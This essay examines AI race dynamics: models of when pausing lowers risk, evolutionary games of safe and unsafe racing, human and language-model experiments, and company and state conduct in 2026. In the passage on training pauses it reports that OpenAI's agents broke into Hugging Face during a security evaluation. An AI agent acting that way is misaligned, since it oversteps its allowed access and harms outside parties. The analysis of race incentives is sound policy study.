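Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude in *Existential Risk and Growth* that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically above zero and may easily be high. Much earlier work treated a halt in technological progress as perfectly safe, but a halt leaves the world exposed indefinitely to any dangerous technology that already exists. Progress can bring protective technologies sooner, and it can make societies richer and so more willing to pay for safety.

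In an earlier version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) name two exceptions: when policy fails badly enough, and when acceleration itself creates danger. Experiments may be an example of the second. Running the same experiments sooner leaves their total risk unchanged, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026). But if the danger rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments, running them faster increases their total risk.

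Gan's model contains the same mechanism. If safety research produced no knowledge, slowing down would only add months of exposure, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. The two papers differ mainly in what speeds up. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 result concerns an acceleration of all technology, including protective technology, whereas a race speeds up capability research and safety research may gain little. Their result therefore does not show that racing is safe, and Gan's does not justify slowing technology in general.

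The condition under which slowing helps is easiest to see for a pause. Suppose a lab stops advancing but keeps its current system in use and continues safety research, then resumes the same path. Under Gan's assumptions, a pause of any length lowers the total risk if

monthly learning rate × hazard still ahead > monthly hazard of the current system.

The baseline learning rate is 0.086. The table applies this condition at three points on the full-speed path, using Gan's hazard functions. At month 15, for example, the total hazard per unit of capability is 0.38 × 3, half of it is state hazard, and capability is rising by 0.093 a month. The current system's hazard is therefore 0.5 × 0.38 × 3 × 0.093, or 0.053 a month.

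| Pause begins | Hazard still ahead | Monthly benefit of learning | Monthly hazard of the current system | Effect of a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | Safer |
| Month 15 | 1.04 | 0.090 | 0.053 | Safer |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | More dangerous |

The effect of a pause reverses at about month 16. A pause at month 17 would reduce the risk only if safety research were about 3.2 times as productive. Moving the idle research computing to safety would make learning only 2.2 times as fast. The lab could also withdraw the dangerous system while it worked on a fix, which would remove much of the danger of waiting.

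The AI Futures Project, by contrast, considers late delay the most valuable, because smarter AI could help with alignment. It criticises limits that hold research to a constant share because they add most of their time early on. Gan's baseline keeps the productivity of safety research constant, so it leaves out this benefit. Whether a late pause helps therefore depends on how much more productive safety research becomes as AI improves, and on whether the lab has to keep the dangerous system running.

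How a lab uses a delay can matter more than how long it lasts. A 12-month delay leaves a 47 percent risk if the lab keeps a lower research share throughout. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a lab that instead puts all its computing into safety research for the first year and then follows the original full-speed path. Because computing power quadruples in that year, the lab can repeat the path with an eighth of its computing instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This leaves an 8 percent risk, even with safety research somewhat less productive than in the baseline, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services.

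That result also depends on how productive safety research is. To keep the hazard near 1 percent a month, the lab needs enough safety knowledge to make its final system 57 times less dangerous. At the baseline productivity, this takes at least 17.2 months of pure safety research, and a lab allowed to finish at most a year late has 30 months in total. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or 57 percent, as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can both keep the hazard near 1 percent a month and limit the delay to a year.

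### Checking a calibrated result

1. Separate the inputs from the results. A number that the modeller chose as a target is not a prediction, even if it appears in the abstract.
2. Trace each target to its source, and check that the source was estimating the same thing.
3. For any number fitted to behaviour, look for another explanation of that behaviour, such as a mistaken belief about the risk.
4. If the result divides the blame between causes, ask for the figures with the causes removed in the opposite order.
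5. Halve and double the least certain inputs. Note where the model stops having a solution, and whether credible forecasts fall in that range.
6. Find out what the developers do during any delay, and which dangerous systems stay in use.
7. Before accepting that a policy has no effect, check that the model gives it some way of having one.

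## Testing the models against experiments and real conduct

The models described so far assume that racers work out their best choice. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) assumes instead that racers copy whoever is doing well. Few race models have been tested on people, but members of the same group later turned this one into a game with real money.

### When imitation spreads unsafe development

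Racers from a population of 100 compete in pairs to complete a set number of steps. In each round, a racer plays either Safe, which costs a little and moves it one step, or Unsafe, which is free and moves it v steps, with v above 1. The first to finish wins a large prize, and each round also brings a small income. A racer that always plays Unsafe loses everything with probability p, and one that plays Unsafe half the time does so with probability p/2. One racer's loss does not hurt its rival.

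The table gives the row player's average earnings per round when the prize is so large and so near that the income from each round hardly matters. The earnings of two safe racers are set at 1.

| | Rival always plays Safe | Rival always plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Always Unsafe | 2v(1 − p) | v(1 − p) |

Two safe racers do better than two unsafe ones when p is above 1 − 1/v. But in a population split evenly between the two strategies, unsafe racers earn more when p is below 1 − 1/(3v), so others copy them and unsafe play spreads. At v = 1.5, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent.

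| Risk p | Better for both racers | What spreads | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe | Unsafe | Deadlock |
| 33% to 67% | Safe | Unsafe | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 67% to 78% | Safe | Unsafe | Stag hunt |
| Above 78% | Safe | Safe | Stag hunt |

Han and colleagues recommend regulation only when the risk is between 33 and 78 percent, where unsafe play spreads although it harms the racers. Racers are careful anyway when the risk is higher, and enforcing safety when it is lower would make them worse off. The upper limit rises with more than two racers, because a single unsafe racer can take the prize from all the safe ones.

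The argument against regulation at low risk depends on how the model counts earnings. Because it averages them per round, a prize that arrives 1.5 times as fast counts as 1.5 times as large. If the prize is worth the same whenever it arrives, v drops out of the table. Two safe racers then earn more than two unsafe ones at any risk above zero, and unsafe play spreads at risks up to 67 percent. The model also counts only what the racers earn. Han and colleagues get the same thresholds when the racers share the setback, but they don't model harm to people outside the race.

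When the prize is far off, regulation can backfire in another way. With Han and colleagues' values and no detection of unsafe play, two safe racers each earn 1 per round and two unsafe racers each earn 2(1 − p), so both do better with Unsafe if p is below 50 percent. But starting with Safe and then copying the rival gives up little, and this strategy spreads against constant unsafe play once p is above 25 percent. When p is between 25 and 50 percent, the racers are therefore more cautious than is good for them, and closer monitoring makes this worse.

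*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models a race in which safe racers can punish unsafe rivals by slowing them down or reward safe rivals by speeding them up. Either action also slows the racer who takes it. Punishment usually reduces unsafe play more than reward does. But if punishing slows the punisher only a little and the target a lot, it also suppresses unsafe play when the risk is low, and the racers would then be better off without the punishment.

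Rewards do not have this side effect. In the short race, suppose v = 1.5 and a reward adds 3 to the receiver's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's. Safe racers that give rewards then outcompete unsafe ones when the risk is above 44 percent. Without rewards, the threshold is 78 percent. But safe racers that accept rewards and give none do better still, so few racers keep giving them. Han and colleagues prefer rewards when nobody knows how risky a technology is, but this advice also depends on counting faster arrival as a benefit.

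In the basic model, every racer is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) finds much less unsafe play when a few racers have many connections and most have few. Arranging the racers on a regular grid makes almost no difference. The paper suggests that regulators could influence a whole industry through its best-connected members. However, its simulations use between 100 and 1,024 racers, far more than the number of leading AI developers.

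Imitation is also a doubtful assumption for a race that happens only once. Companies can see which release strategy earned more last year and copy it, but nobody could learn from a catastrophe that ended the race. The model therefore fits repeated product releases better than a single race to superintelligence.

### People in a race for two pounds

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports how people played this game. The experimenters recruited 471 people online and analysed the choices of 338. Each played a company racing against one other participant. A Safe choice moved the player 1 step and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. In each round, players earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe player 0.6. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent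 chance of being the last.

The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. A winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. A loser kept their earnings regardless of how often they had chosen Unsafe.

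The experimenters predicted in advance that people would play Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, but they did not. People who accepted more risk in a separate gambling task also did not play Unsafe more often. The table compares participants' choices from the second round onwards with the predictions of a four-strategy version of the evolutionary model.

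| Maximum risk | Unsafe play predicted | Unsafe play observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 64% |
| 60% | 98% | 56% |
| 90% | 2% | 56% |

The model's clearest prediction, that unsafe play would collapse between 60 and 90 percent, therefore failed. The experimenters got closer to the observed pattern by assuming that players copy success only weakly and often choose at random. They made that adjustment after seeing the data, so the improved fit is not a successful prediction.

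The scoring rules may explain why the maximum risk mattered so little. In a race of nine rounds, the expected length, a player who always chooses Safe against a rival who does the same gets 59 points. If that player chooses Unsafe once, it finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even when the maximum risk is 90 percent, its risk of a setback is only 10 percent, and its expected earnings rise to 99 points. In the terms used earlier, decisiveness m is infinite, and a player can win by taking very little risk.

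The rival's last move was the best predictor of an unsafe choice. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when only the rival had chosen Unsafe in the previous round as when both had chosen Safe. That difference would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. In the preregistered analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the odds were only 1.3 times as high (p = 0.057). Part of the larger figure may therefore reflect reckless pairs rather than players responding to each other.

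The effect in the title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe rose by about 34 percent for each step it was behind. This result is barely significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the player's first move. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and its rival Safe, the odds fell by about 16 percent for each step behind. In a simpler analysis without these distinctions, players who were behind chose Unsafe slightly less often than players who were ahead.

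The signs may be mixed because unsafe play moves a player forward. Habitually unsafe players therefore tend to be ahead, which could hide a real effect of falling behind. To separate that effect from players' habits, an experiment would have to give some players a head start at random. Until someone runs one, the evidence for the laggard's gamble described earlier is thin.

### Language models in the same game

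Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Among the seven models compared, the rate was 17 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano, and 73 to 83 percent for three Gemini models from Google.

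GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average but did not play like a person. The rival's last move was by far the best predictor of human choices, but it hardly helped to predict GPT-5.4-nano's. Most of the other models kept to a few patterns of play. Pham and colleagues found eleven common patterns, which covered 87 percent of the players' records from the first five rounds. Human players used all eleven, while Claude Opus 5 used only two. About half of GPT-5.4-nano's records fitted none of the eleven.

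It is unclear whether the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from outside the comparison, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time. Telling a model that it was playing a risk-loving executive rather than a very cautious one also raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Human players' measured taste for risk made almost no difference.

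The results are a reason for caution when using language models to represent governments or companies in a simulated race, because the choice of model and prompt could determine the outcome regardless of the game's incentives.

### What a private risk can show

The human experiment suggests that people respond to what their rival does, so a model in which racers choose once and never react leaves out something important. But the same research group built the evolutionary model and took part in both experiments, and no outside team has repeated the human one.

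Experiments with stakes of a few pounds cannot show how people would weigh a catastrophe, because someone who loses £2 can simply go on to the next online task. Larger stakes raise both the fear of disaster and the temptation to win, so the experiments could overstate or understate the risks people would take.

A more serious limitation, which higher pay would not remove, is that each player's risk-taking endangered only that player. A reckless rival was a threat only because it might win the prize. In models with a shared hazard, one competitor's recklessness can kill the others, so a leader has a reason to slow down and wait for a laggard, and a laggard can be in danger without taking any risk itself. The experiment tested neither situation. Players also could not talk, hide their moves or sign an agreement, so the experiment provides no evidence on the effects of secrecy or verification.

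A closer test would wipe out both players' earnings if either had a setback, and vary how soon each could see the other's moves. The pacing model predicts that players would show more restraint if they could see each other's moves sooner. Tan's preemption model predicts that even then, players would rush if they thought their rival was about to finish.

### Did the companies race or pace?

Companies face real stakes, but nobody can repeat 2026 with different rivals to see how they would have acted. A racing company would be expected to spend less on safety when a rival catches up, while a pacing company would be expected to slow down when it believes the danger has grown, and to stay slow if its rivals do the same.

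The companies' written promises are consistent with a stag hunt, but also with an intention to race, since a company that wanted an excuse to race would also make its restraint conditional on its rivals. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows it to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The top position changes hands about every seven weeks, so a promise to pause only with a significant lead may never require a pause.

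Shorter testing looks more like racing. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to evaluate new models, whereas testers of GPT-4 had months. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both accounts could be true. Outsiders could judge whether the shorter tests worked as well if they knew how many dangerous abilities those tests missed.

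The training pauses of August and September 2026 look more like pacing. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, during a security evaluation in July. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood in the industry to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and may not overtake, but added that the companies had no formal agreement to slow. The comparison overstates how constrained the companies were, since racing drivers are penalized for overtaking under a yellow flag.

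OpenAI paused again in September, this time halting training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later said that the pause had weakened its position against competitors, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026), a Chinese business news report. If so, the pause was more than publicity, but OpenAI is the only source for this claim.

The pacing model predicts that a developer will pause after an accident if it raises its estimate of the hazard. Any company also pauses when a product fails, whether or not it has rivals. A lasting slowdown would have counted against the preemption model, but thezvi's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by late November. The pauses therefore show that a leading company will stop for weeks to fix a fault, but not that it will accept a slower pace.

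In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the industry to pace frontier development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. A company could agree whether or not it planned to follow through, so agreement doesn't show which game the companies are in. If they are in a stag hunt, though, such statements can help by making each company more confident that the others will cooperate.

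Anthropic made a larger sacrifice on 30 November, when it announced that it would delay the main training of its next flagship model from November to January at the earliest. According to UA.News, Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if safety work was not far enough along by January. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 other employees were following.

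This fits pacing better than anything else the companies did in 2026. Anthropic slowed down before its rivals had promised to, and no accident had forced it to. The delay will set Anthropic back modestly, by less than six weeks of progress, because smaller research projects are continuing. At the recent rate, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points on Epoch AI's index, and six weeks is nearly as long as the typical leading model stays in first place.

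Other motives could also explain the delay. Anthropic used the time to move sensitive models to isolated computers and fix more than 18,000 security weaknesses. Both steps make its technology harder to steal, which a company bent on winning would also want. It had also raised $81.3 billion in a share offering eleven days earlier, so it could afford to wait. In his essay, Amodei called for a federal law requiring risk assessments before each training run and audits by government agencies or licensed organisations. A large company can bear the cost of such rules more easily than a small one. Anthropic's concern about safety may still be sincere, but the delay alone doesn't show how the company weighs winning against disaster.

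OpenAI responded within hours by proposing a limit on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, to be raised as safety techniques improve. This is close to the plan in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where capability rises no faster than safety research. According to UA.News and Yicai, however, OpenAI proposed a rule for everyone rather than a matching delay.

A rule like that needs a measure of capability that rivals can check. A few days earlier, OpenAI had suggested perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI published figures on how its models' perplexity had improved and asked other companies to do the same, thezvi reports. Publishing perplexity during training would let rivals notice sooner that a company is speeding up. But the measure would miss some cheating, because a company could keep perplexity constant and still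 make its model much more capable through later training on tasks such as coding.

Slower releases can also hide a race that continues inside the companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest models. Part of the debate inside the companies is about whether to keep those models for internal use only. If the companies do so and use the models to speed up their research, outsiders will see fewer releases while capability grows faster.

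The companies' actions over the next few months will test the models better than the statements do. If OpenAI and Google postpone their large training runs while Anthropic waits, the companies are probably in a game where restraint by one encourages restraint by others. If nobody follows and Anthropic resumes in January with its safety targets unmet, the racing models will fit the events better. If Anthropic keeps waiting although nobody follows, either it sees a hazard high enough to justify slowing alone, or it values something the models leave out.

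### Is there a race between states, or only talk of one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing. Governments persuaded by the description could skimp on safety and treat cooperation as a weakness, which could start a real race. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh applied this argument to claims that the United States must beat China to superintelligence, and found little evidence that China was racing to build it.

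The games described earlier show when this objection applies. In the stag hunt with d₁ = 0.4 and d₂ = 0.5, each state pauses if it is more than 52 percent confident that its rival will pause. Suppose both are initially 60 percent confident, but a year of speeches about an unavoidable race lowers their confidence to 45 percent. Both now race, and when each sees the other racing, the speeches' prediction seems correct. Their expected payoffs fall from 0.70 to 0.35, although the technology hasn't changed.

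Rhetoric can also change what leaders think they would lose by coming second. The same game becomes a prisoner's dilemma once enmity e rises above 0.8, so leaders who come to believe that second place means subjugation will race even against a rival that pauses. But if the states were in a prisoner's dilemma from the start, they would have raced without the rhetoric, so blaming the rhetoric assumes that restraint was possible before it.

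There is little direct evidence that race talk makes people less careful. Han and colleagues warn that belief in a race could lead developers to cut corners whether or not the race is real, but they do not test this. The human experiment did not test it either, because every participant read instructions to compete for "technological supremacy" and no group played the same game without the language of a race. Pham and colleagues did vary the story given to Qwen2.5-7B while keeping the rules fixed, and its rate of unsafe play ranged from zero to about 33 percent. But this model could barely keep score, so the result is weak evidence of how presidents would act.

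The Chinese government's published aims are mixed. Its 2017 national AI plan set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which sounds like a race. But Xi Jinping told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI development should focus strongly on applications, and the "AI Plus" plan that followed sets targets for adoption, not for reaching AGI. This is the strongest evidence for Ó hÉigeartaigh's case, because a government that believed the first superintelligence would decide everything would have little reason to measure success by how many factories and offices use ordinary AI.

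People who see a race reply that China's published plans are a poor guide to what it could do. DeepSeek's founder has said that his company's goal is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that the ultimate goal was superintelligence. Chinese models are only about seven months behind, so Beijing could decide to race later and start close to the front. It might also have good reasons to keep quiet about a serious attempt. American chip controls leave China short of the computing power for the largest training runs. That shortage might even explain its emphasis on applications, and the emphasis might not last if China had more chips.

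This reply justifies preparing for a Chinese attempt, but it does not show that one is under way. If the American government treats the possibility as a fact, it may repeat its mistake about the German bomb and race a rival that has not entered the race. If it dismisses the possibility, it may notice a real attempt too late. The two views lead to different predictions about how China would use its chips. A government in an all-out race for superintelligence would concentrate its scarce computing power in one or two enormous training runs, even if hospitals and factories had to wait, whereas one that mainly wanted adoption would spread the chips across many users.
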